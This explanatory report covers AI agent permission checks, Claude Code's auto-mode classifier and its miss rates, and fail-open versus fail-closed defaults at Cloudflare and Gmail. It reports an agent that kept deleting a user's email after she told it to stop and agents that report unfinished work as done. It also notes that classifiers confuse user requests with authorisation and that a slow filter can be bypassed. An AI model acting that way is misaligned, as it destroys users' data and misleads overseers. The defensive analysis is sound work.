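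In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that trial probably could not have revealed the fault because it would not have triggered compaction.

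Yue saw from her phone what the agent was doing and sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, but it kept going. She had to run to the computer to end its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, a message containing only the word "stop", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. Two of Yue's messages included the word but contained other words too, which may be why they didn't work. People in a hurry rarely remember exact commands, so an agent would be safer if any message from its user made it pause a deletion.

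The press coverage does not report whether Yue got the emails back, but she could probably have recovered most of them. The commands in her screenshots moved messages to Gmail's trash. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days and archived messages indefinitely. If an employer manages the account, its administrator can restore messages for up to 25 days after they are permanently deleted, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

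Yue also saw the mistake as it happened. If the agent had wrongly trashed a few dozen messages overnight, she might not have noticed before Gmail deleted them for good. An agent can reduce this risk by moving everything it removes to a dated folder that never empties itself. The user can then see how many messages the agent moved and put them all back in one step.

### Instructions in a chat and rules outside the model

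Yue's instruction worked only while the model could read it and followed it. A rule enforced by the software that runs the agent's commands doesn't depend on the model's memory. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes both kinds of limit for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| How the user sets the limit | What Claude Code does | Can compaction remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| An "ask" rule in the settings | Asks the user before any matching action | No |
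| A "deny" rule in the settings | Refuses any matching action | No |
| A sentence in the conversation | A second model reads the sentence and blocks matching actions | Yes |

The second model rereads the conversation at each check, so it loses the limit if compaction removes the sentence that states it. Claude Code can therefore fail the way OpenClaw did. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule.

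A weakness of rules is that they match the form of a command and not its purpose. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in controls. One of these instructions is "never commit secrets", which means never saving passwords and similar data in a project's history. A rule can match the command that saves files, but it can't detect whether the files contain a password.

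Denying all deletions would have protected Yue's inbox, but it would also have stopped the agent from making the deletions Yue approved. Asking before each deletion would have produced hundreds of prompts. The agent should instead have had read-only access while it prepared a list of suggested deletions, then asked Yue to approve the list as a whole.

### Which actions can someone undo?

Agents take too many actions for a person to check each one, so developers must choose which ones to have checked. They can sort actions by how well someone could reverse them. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky actions by agents, gives each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. The table applies its categories to email.

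| What can undo the action | Reversibility score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An exact reverse | Full | Archiving a message |
| A reverse that works for a limited time | Full until the deadline, then zero | Moving a message to the trash |
| A partial remedy | Reduced by what is lost | Accepting a booking that has a cancellation fee |
| Nothing, because the action uses something up | Zero | Deleting the only copy of a message |
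| Nothing, because the effect is outside the system | Zero | Sending a message to a customer |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context from the outside world. Developers can always roll back the context by cutting text from it, but they can only partly roll back the world. For example, if an agent reads the wrong file and emails it to a stranger, developers can remove the file's contents from the agent's context but not from the stranger's inbox. This is a reason to let most reads through and check anything that leaves the user's systems.

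The name of a command often isn't enough to place it in the table. Deleting a file does little harm if there is another copy. Programmers usually keep such copies with Git, a version control program that stores each version of a project they commit (save to its history). Git's hard reset command discards all changes since the last commit. This is harmless if there are none, but could otherwise destroy a day's work. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, before running a command like this, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work and passes the result to the model that decides whether to allow the command.

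### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before editing files or running most commands. Auto mode, a newer setting, replaces most of those requests with an automatic check. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

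Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code decides which actions to check before they run. After applying the user's own rules, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, because this changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit most files inside the project folder, because the user can review the edits and reverse them with version control. A second language model, called a classifier, reads all other proposed actions and decides whether to block them. These include most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

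Version control is a good reason to exempt edits from needing permission, but Git can restore only committed work. If the agent overwrites an hour of uncommitted work, the user has to rely on other copies, such as the checkpoints Claude Code saves during a session.

The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's systems. By default, it blocks mass deletion from cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and changes to software that customers are using. Permission also depends on who created the item affected, so an agent may cancel jobs it started in the same session but may not permanently destroy files that existed before the session began.

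Sometimes the classifier can't tell what a command would do. For example, a delete command may identify its target with a variable, a placeholder whose value came from output that the classifier never sees. Claude Code blocks such a command until the agent repeats it with the exact location or the user names that location. In effect, it treats an unknown target as a risk, whereas OpenAI's moderation service gave unassessed images a score of zero.

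Users can authorise most blocked actions, but they have to be specific. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. The classifier uses the user's messages and the agent's commands to decide whether an action is authorised. It does not read the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might influence its decision.

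### Fewer false alarms, more misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the slower second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these results in March 2026.

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
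| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 simulated cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. By these figures, it overturned about 95% of the blocks on harmless actions and 11% of the blocks on real dangerous actions.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the slower check prevents about 810 false alarms and causes one extra miss. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than roughly 800 false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent usually retries once, looking for another way to do the task. At ten cents a retry, 800 false alarms cost $80, far less than losing a company's database would.

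Counting only retries leaves out how people react to frequent interruptions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. With both checks, false alarms would reach that limit after about 5,000 harmless actions, but with the quick check alone they would reach it after about 235. Many users interrupted that often would probably switch to the mode that allows nearly everything, and then no check would catch the dangerous commands.

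The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission for a force push.

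Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the March figures may no longer apply. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) later found the two-stage design still in use, and found the same design in another agent, Qwen Code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that, in an independent benchmark, automated permission systems missed some unauthorised actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

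### How many dangerous commands people stop

People approving an agent's commands are often not careful, so a miss rate of 17% may not be as poor as it sounds beside a careful human reviewer. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with the agent. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to the classifier.

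| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Prompting the testers about every command as well would have raised the classifier's figure only to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

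Because of approval fatigue, the testers went from stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results did not change with session length.

These figures can go into the earlier formula for imperfect reviewers, in which asking is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above *r*/(*hL*). Suppose a prompt costs $1 of the user's time (*r*) and a dangerous command would destroy files worth $5,000 (*L*).

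| Share of dangerous commands people stop (*h*) | Asking is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 17% | 1 in 850 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 680 |
| 5% | 1 in 250 |

With *h* = 0.136, the threshold is about seven times as high as for a perfect reviewer, and after 50 prompts it is 20 times as high. Prompts that made sense at the start of a session may therefore waste time by the end.

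Above the threshold, asking is better than letting the command run, but it may still not be safe. If a command has a 10% chance of destroying the $5,000 of files, running it unchecked costs $500 on average. Asking an inattentive user reduces that to $433, including the dollar for the prompt. Asking before deleting valuable files is good advice only if the user will read the question. Otherwise, it is safer for the agent to refuse or to make a copy first.

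An unnecessary block also does little harm to a coding agent's work, because the agent can usually just retry. If a retry is less disruptive than interrupting a person, the system needs no review band and should either allow or block each action. Auto mode mostly does this, although some blocks do harm that a retry can't fix, and the user may then have to step in.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

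Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people accept fewer prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. The swapped commands were clearly dangerous, but in real use a harmful command may look like a reasonable next step, which would make it harder for people and classifiers to spot.

The March cases had the opposite bias because they included dangerous commands that employees had already refused and the classifier might miss. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

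Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are routine and deserve approval, so this doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they check. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

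The company also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users had chosen their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if that mode caused just as much harm.

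Independent researchers have also found that people often approve commands without reading them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as deleting files or using the internet, without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote, perhaps because a command's side effects may never show up in the code.

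Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to be more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own behavior, and the sample was not representative.

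People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of those seven. With *h* at about 0.6, the threshold for asking would be less than twice that for a perfect reviewer.

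Several differences could explain this. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so people had reason to pay attention. The out-of-bounds actions were also not necessarily dangerous. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have wanted. But 35% of those asked about every action also approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

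Asking participants less often did not make them more careful. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten for the person, including all seven that were out of bounds. This group refused 53.9% of those seven, a slightly smaller share than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Setting rules in advance did not improve decisions either. Yan let a third group set rules for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about.

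### Making a question worth reading

Ten prompts instead of 18 is a small change when a working day may involve hundreds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems that refer an agent's actions to a person, one five times a day and the other 500 times. It argues that the second has the worse outcome because of approval fatigue, and treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, with each question using some of it.

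Asking users to approve a plan before the agent starts can save their attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They evidently read plans more closely, although many probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. A plan also can't list every command the agent will need, so later checks are still necessary.

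A prompt must also show the user what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

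*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide which agent actions need permission, recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since people may approve from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. Repeated approvals on their own are therefore a poor reason for an agent to ask less often.

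*Shall We Approve?* (2026) judges a command by what it does in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent lasting harm. In one example, the user asks the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrites a source file. The overwrite isn't apparent from the command's text, but it is obvious from a list of the changed files. This method can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a message the command has sent.

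Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each step and more on watching the agent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that these users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. Interrupting can prevent harm only if the user sees the problem in time and the agent obeys, and in Yue's case the agent ignored her even though she saw the problem within minutes.

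### When the classifier blocks an action or gives no verdict

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code shows a notice and adds the action to the "Recently denied" list, where the user can approve a retry. The agent is also told of the block and can try something else. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change either limit.

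Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be bad luck. If false alarms occurred at random in 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 15 million, but in practice they cluster. If the classifier has no record that a company owns a particular server, for example, it will block every attempt to use that server. Three blocks therefore suggest that either the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't or the classifier is missing information, and the user is well placed to tell which.

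Returning the decision to a person helps only if the person reads the prompt. In the August experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked. A prompt that follows three blocks is rarer than an ordinary one and should get more attention, but the experiment did not test this.

Claude Code denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict, either because a separate safety system rejects the classifier's request or because the classifier's response is unreadable. According to Anthropic's documentation, these denials don't trigger the usual notice or appear under "Recently denied". Denials caused by the separate safety system also don't count toward the limits of three and 20.

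The agent still receives an error message for such a denial, and a user can find it under the command in the full record of the conversation. This is better than the hospital software in Spokane, which indicated to clinicians that their lost orders had gone through. But a user who relies on the list of denials will not know that it is incomplete.

Other failures lead to different defaults. According to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's guide to error messages, if the classifier is overloaded, the agent can still read and edit project files but has to retry anything else. If the conversation is too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user.

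In an unattended session, the agent has nobody to ask for permission. In March, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached either limit. By September, its default was to skip the blocked action and continue with the rest of the task. This avoids losing hours of work over one blocked step, but the user may not realise that the step is missing. Suppose an agent is working overnight and can't run the command that backs up a folder. If it finishes everything else and reports success, the user will probably not discover the missing backup until they need it.

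This worry is realistic because 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken. An unattended session should therefore end with a list of every action that did not run, including those for which the classifier returned no verdict. Claude Code should compile the list from its own records rather than rely on the agent, which may lose track of a denied action as OpenClaw did with Yue's instruction.

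## Cloudflare and Gmail: what happens when the classifier stops working

When Claude Code's classifier returns no verdict, the agent is not allowed to act. Engineers call this failing closed, which means the system stops an item if it cannot check it. A system that fails open lets the item through unchecked. Neither term implies that the result is safe. For example, a spam filter that fails closed protects people from fraud but also blocks their legitimate mail.

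In November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot filter made many websites unreachable. By contrast, when much of Gmail's spam checking failed in January 2026, Google still delivered the mail, with a warning on it.

### How a database change took websites down

Cloudflare relays traffic between visitors and its customers' websites. Its bot filter gives requests a score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, 1 means the company is quite certain that a program sent the request, and 99 means it is quite certain that a person did. Customers use the score in their own rules, for example to block requests that score below 30.

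The model behind the score reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because bot operators change tactics quickly. The file broke on 18 November, after engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC so that users could see details of some previously hidden tables (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the file retrieved the columns of a particular table without specifying the database, so after the change it returned the same columns from two databases and the file contained duplicates.

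The proxy, the program that relays the traffic, had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file went over the limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would be more than a tripling.)

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy to a newer one at the time. The newer proxy crashed when it read the file, and visitors got an error page. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked low scores turned away large numbers of real visitors, while sites that did not use the score in their rules were unaffected. Nobody seems to have chosen either result. The newer proxy's code had no instructions for what to do if reading the file failed.

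An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but finding the cause took much longer. The database change was spreading gradually, so each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, went down by coincidence. At 14:30, three hours after the first errors, they ended the worst of the outage by restoring an earlier version of the file. The proxy could have done the same within seconds if it had kept the last file that worked.

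Customers on the older proxy could have restored access to their sites by switching off the rule that was blocking everyone. But the dashboard's login page depended on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. Turnstile had failed too, so most customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings.

### Why a missing score must not look like a low one

Cloudflare uses zero, which is not on its scale, to mean "not computed", and warns that it does not mean a request is safe or human. A rule that compares numbers treats zero like any other number, so its effect depends on how the customer wrote it. The rules below are suggestions from Cloudflare's page *Challenge bad bots*, which the company updated in April 2026. A challenge is a quick test that most people pass and most bots fail.

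| Suggested rule | Effect on a request with a score of zero |
|---|---|
| Block if the score is below 30, except for known good bots | Blocks it |
| Block if the score is exactly 1 | Lets it through |
| Challenge if the score is above 1 and below 30 | Lets it through without a challenge |

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests a minute, 200 of them from bots, and uses the first rule. On a normal day, the rule blocks most of the 200. Then the model fails, and the proxy fills in a zero because the score field needs a number. Zero is less than 30, so the rule blocks all 1,000 requests, including the 800 from people. No part of the software reports an error, because each part did what it was programmed to do. The shop's log shows the 800 requests from people as bot traffic, and a model trained on those logged scores could learn to treat ordinary customers as bots.

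Filling in 99 instead would admit every bot and log the whole day's traffic as human. The shop knows that about one in five unscored requests comes from a bot, and neither extreme score reflects that.

The software should therefore use one field to record whether the model ran and another for the score, left empty if there is none. A rule can then check the first field before it uses the score. Cloudflare's customers can get most of the benefit by blocking scores from 1 to 29 and writing a separate rule for zeros, which might send those visitors a challenge. A customer could easily miss the need for this, because Cloudflare's *Bot Management variables*, the reference page for rule writers, describes the score as a whole number between 1 and 99 and gives an example that tests for anything below 30.

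Some requests score zero even when the classifier is working. Cloudflare's *Bot Management skips* lists requests that never get a score, such as those to certain internal addresses and commands to clear stored copies of pages. Tracking the usual share of zeros would give a site a good alarm, since that share would have jumped to 100% on the older proxy when the classifier failed.

### What Cloudflare promised and what it finished

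Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, before it had finished its repairs. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to code that correctly skipped a rule and then tried to read the skipped rule's result. This time the older proxy failed and the newer one did not. In both outages, a program encountered a condition that its programmers had assumed could not occur.

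Two weeks later Cloudflare published a repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), which identified two places where the November fault could have stopped. When the bot filter could not read the new file, it should have used validated defaults. At worst it would have lost its most recent fine-tuning. If the whole filter failed, the proxy should have let the traffic pass with "a passable classification".

A placeholder score of 50 would have kept the shop open, because it is above the cutoff of 30. It would do this more reliably than passing traffic unscored, which Cloudflare had suggested earlier that month. If unscored traffic still carries a zero, the customer's rule will block it even though the proxy lets it through. Nobody could tell a placeholder 50 from a real one, so it would also need a marker, which could go in the field that Cloudflare's logs already have for the source of each score.

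The plan's main item was staged rollouts. Cloudflare already released new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of its customers, and reversed the release automatically if something went wrong. But configuration changes, including the bot filter's file, had gone everywhere within seconds. Slower updates give bot operators a little more time. In November Cloudflare had called it critical to send this file out rapidly, but a month later it wrote that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. The later view seems right for this file, since getting an update an hour late harms a site much less than a three-hour outage.

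By May 2026, Cloudflare had reported finishing the work that would have prevented both outages. A system called Snapstone now releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them if they cause trouble. When services can't read new data, they keep using the last good version where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". Otherwise, they fail open or closed, as each team has decided for its service. The bot filter would keep its old file, or fail open if it had none.

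This is the company's own account, and its claim that a repeat of the November fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic is a prediction. Cloudflare (2026) also describes an outage on 20 February, while the programme was still under way. It involved the system customers use to announce their internet addresses, where the programme was trying to remove risky manual steps.

### Gmail delivers the mail unscanned

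Gmail's trouble began at 13:02 UTC on Saturday, 24 January 2026. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a component that analyses incoming mail had a temporary error, and the software that depended on it kept retrying. The retries overloaded the spam checks and related systems for hours after the original error.

Suppose, for illustration, that the checkers can handle 1,200 requests a second and normally get 1,000. If every check starts to fail and the mail system tries each message up to four times, they get 4,000 requests a second. Most attempts then time out, and the checkers waste capacity on requests the mail system has already abandoned. Fixing the original error does not end the overload, because the retries now cause failures that lead to more retries.

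Google's engineers added capacity, reduced the number of retries and limited their rate. They also switched off some functions, including one type of message analysis, so the rest of the spam checks could recover. For the longer term, Google promised to drop the least important work first during an overload and to make every part of the system follow the time limits on requests, so that it stops working on abandoned ones.

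Spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google delivered the affected messages with a banner saying that Gmail "hasn't scanned this message for spam". Some messages lacked the labels that sort promotions and social updates into separate tabs, and TechSpot (2026) reported complaints that such mail was arriving in the main inbox. Some mail arrived late, generally by ten minutes or less. Google reported that it lost no messages but did not say how many harmful ones reached an inbox.

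Google had other ways to handle mail it could not check.

| Default during the outage | Genuine mail | Spam and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver with a banner | Arrives, mixed with junk | Arrives with a warning |
| Send to the spam folder | Stays hidden unless the user looks | Stays hidden |
| Hold until the checks work | Arrives up to five hours late | Goes to spam after a proper check |
| Refuse | The sender has to try again | Does not arrive |

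The spam folder is a safe place for a genuine message only if the user rescues it in time. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* states that Gmail deletes messages marked as spam after 30 days. A job offer that arrived there on 24 January would have been deleted around 23 February unless the applicant had checked the folder. On most days the risk is acceptable because few genuine messages end up there. During the outage, a large amount of genuine mail would have gone to spam, and few people would have known to look for it.

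With the banner, users lost some time and some protection but kept their mail. They could also see which messages Gmail had not checked before Google posted the first notice on its status page, three and a half hours into the incident. The banner was less useful for spotting fraud, because most of the messages that carried it were presumably harmless, and people soon stop reading a warning they see on everything. Google noted that warnings might remain on older messages after the repair. Rescanning those messages and removing the banner from harmless ones would have made the remaining warnings more informative.

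A short delay did damage when the message was a security code. Engadget's *Google says it's fixed the Gmail issue that led to flooded inboxes* (2026) mentions users who had trouble logging in to other services because their codes were late. Many such codes expire within minutes, so one that arrives after ten minutes may be useless. The user can usually request another, but that one may be late too.

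### Azure's filter and the mark that only a program sees

Gmail's banner reached the person who had to decide whether to trust the message, but Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service reports a similar failure only to software. The service lets developers build language models into their own products, and it runs prompts and answers through classifiers that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the code 200, the standard signal for success, and an error message in the "content_filter_results" field shows that the filter did not run.

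The developer's program has to look for that message. If it doesn't, someone using a homework helper, for example, will see an unfiltered answer that looks like any other. Microsoft recommends that developers check for the error, and a program that finds it can try again, run a second filter or withhold the answer. Even a careful developer could miss the error because the spelling of the field's name differs between versions of the documentation. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an October 2024 version of the page, describes the same behaviour but spells the name without the final "s". A program that looks for the wrong name won't find the field, and may treat the answer as filtered.

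Microsoft could reverse the default and return an error when the filter fails, unless the developer has agreed to accept unfiltered answers. Developers who had forgotten about filter failures would then find out the first time one occurred, which is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder saw in denying access by default. But a filter outage would also stop every product that had not opted out, much as Cloudflare's did. That is probably better for a children's app, but a company that uses the service to summarise its own invoices would gain nothing from the interruption.

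A filter failure can do more harm when the filter checks actions rather than text. Microsoft offers a preview feature that checks an agent's tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something. If a deletion goes ahead because the filter was slow, the user may be unable to reverse it, whereas a reader can ignore an offensive answer.

### The dispute over which way to fail

Security engineers have generally treated denial as the safe default. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci argues that this depends on an assumption Saltzer and Schroeder never stated, that people use computers to get information. If Alice asks for a file and the system refuses, she has only what she had before, so the situation is as safe as it was before she asked.

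The same reasoning can fail when software controls a physical object. People often ask for control because the object is already doing something dangerous, and a refusal lets it continue. One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. Attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic, so the controllers could not reach their home server. The controllers kept restarting to try again until the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system and put it behind a firewall.

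His other main example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which software pushed the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down again nine seconds after the pilots tried to raise it. Massacci describes this as the software denying them administrator rights. The comparison is loose, because the software was acting on readings from a faulty sensor, not checking permissions. The case is closer to Cloudflare's zeros, where a program treated a failed measurement as a real one.

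Massacci's question, whether things are safe if the system refuses, is useful for triage too. During the November outage, Cloudflare Access, which controls who can open a company's internal applications, failed closed. People who were already logged in could continue, but most people who tried to log in had trouble, and those who failed got an error page instead of the application. Failing closed is inconvenient for a payroll system but probably the right default. When a public website refuses someone, though, its owner loses a visitor, and when an inbox refuses a message, the recipient misses it. Letting in a bot or a piece of spam usually does less harm, so public websites and inboxes should normally fail open.

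Denying access can do damage even in access control. Cloudflare admits that both outages lasted longer because its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. By May 2026, it had built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practised using them in a drill. Such routes must not depend on the system they are meant to help fix.

The choice also depends on who could take advantage of the failure. Anyone who can disable the check can get past it if the system fails open, or shut down the whole service if it fails closed. Azure's filter skips requests that it can't process in time, so an attacker could get through by finding a kind of text that slows it down. The attackers in Finland caused a shutdown, perhaps without meaning to, because the system failed closed. An operator should ask which outcome an attacker would want, since a thief would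 want a vault to fail open, but a blackmailer or a rival could benefit if a shop's website failed closed.

When a service fails closed, its users may also respond by removing the check altogether. Some organisations routed traffic around Cloudflare during the outage to get their sites back. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for them to ask afterwards, including who approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. A site that forgot to undo such a change could have been left failing open for months after an outage of a few hours.

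Whether it is better to stay open or close can depend on how long the outage lasts. Suppose a shop loses $1,000 an hour in sales while its site is down. If it stays open without a bot filter, bots cost it $100 an hour at first, and that rate rises steadily by $300 every hour as more bot operators notice. Staying open throughout is cheaper than closing throughout if the outage lasts less than six hours. If the shop can change its mind partway, it should close after three hours, when the bots begin to cost more per hour than the lost sales. Heating is the opposite case, because a shutdown does more harm the longer it lasts. A house can go without heating for an hour, but after a night in a Finnish winter, almost any way of turning it back on is better than waiting.

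Massacci notes that a US government catalogue of security measures requires organisations to choose whether to fail open or closed but doesn't explain how to choose. As a starting point, the operator can use the earlier cost formulas, replacing the missing score with the usual share of harmful items, or a higher share if attackers are likely to know about the outage. If one request in five comes from a bot, wrongly blocking a customer costs $10 and admitting a bot costs 5 cents, then the average cost of an unscored request is $8 if it is blocked and 1 cent if it is admitted.

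### What to try before failing open or closed

Most systems have better options than letting everything through or stopping everything.

| Fallback | Where it helps | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Use the last version that worked | A bad update, as at Cloudflare | Overloaded machines, as at Gmail |
| Use simpler rules | A model that is slow or broken | Rules that run inside the part that failed |
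| Hold the item and retry | Mail and other items that can wait | Web pages and login codes |
| Deliver with a warning | A person who can judge the item | A program that ignores the warning |

The last good version of the classifier is usually the first fallback because it is nearly as accurate as the current one. Using it requires the operator to keep a copy on each machine and to test each new version before discarding the old one.

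Simpler rules catch less but need less computing power. Besides running its main model, Cloudflare compares requests with a database of known malicious patterns, but that kind of check could have continued on 18 November only if it ran separately from the filter that crashed. Google took a similar approach when it switched off one type of analysis so that the other checks could recover. In its design advice for AI products, Microsoft also recommends a fallback, which can be an older technology, a simpler version of the model or a person. It warns that a handover to a person fails if the signal comes too late or the person can't tell what to do next. People can take over only a small part of a large filter's work. For an inbox, that might be messages with attachments from unknown senders.

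Holding an item works well only if the retries are spaced out. A mail system that retried each message every minute would have made nearly 300 attempts per message during Gmail's outage. If it had started with a one-minute wait and doubled the wait after each attempt, it would have made eight. But the ninth would have come more than three and a half hours after the repair, so the operator should also set a maximum wait.

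If none of these is possible, the operator has to choose between failing open and failing closed, and should choose separately for each kind of item. Any fallback should set off an alarm. Cloudflare's crash produced error pages that a test picked up within minutes. A filter that runs on an old file produces no errors, so it can catch slightly fewer bots every week without anyone noticing. The operator should therefore set a maximum age for the file and name the person who gets a call when the file reaches it.
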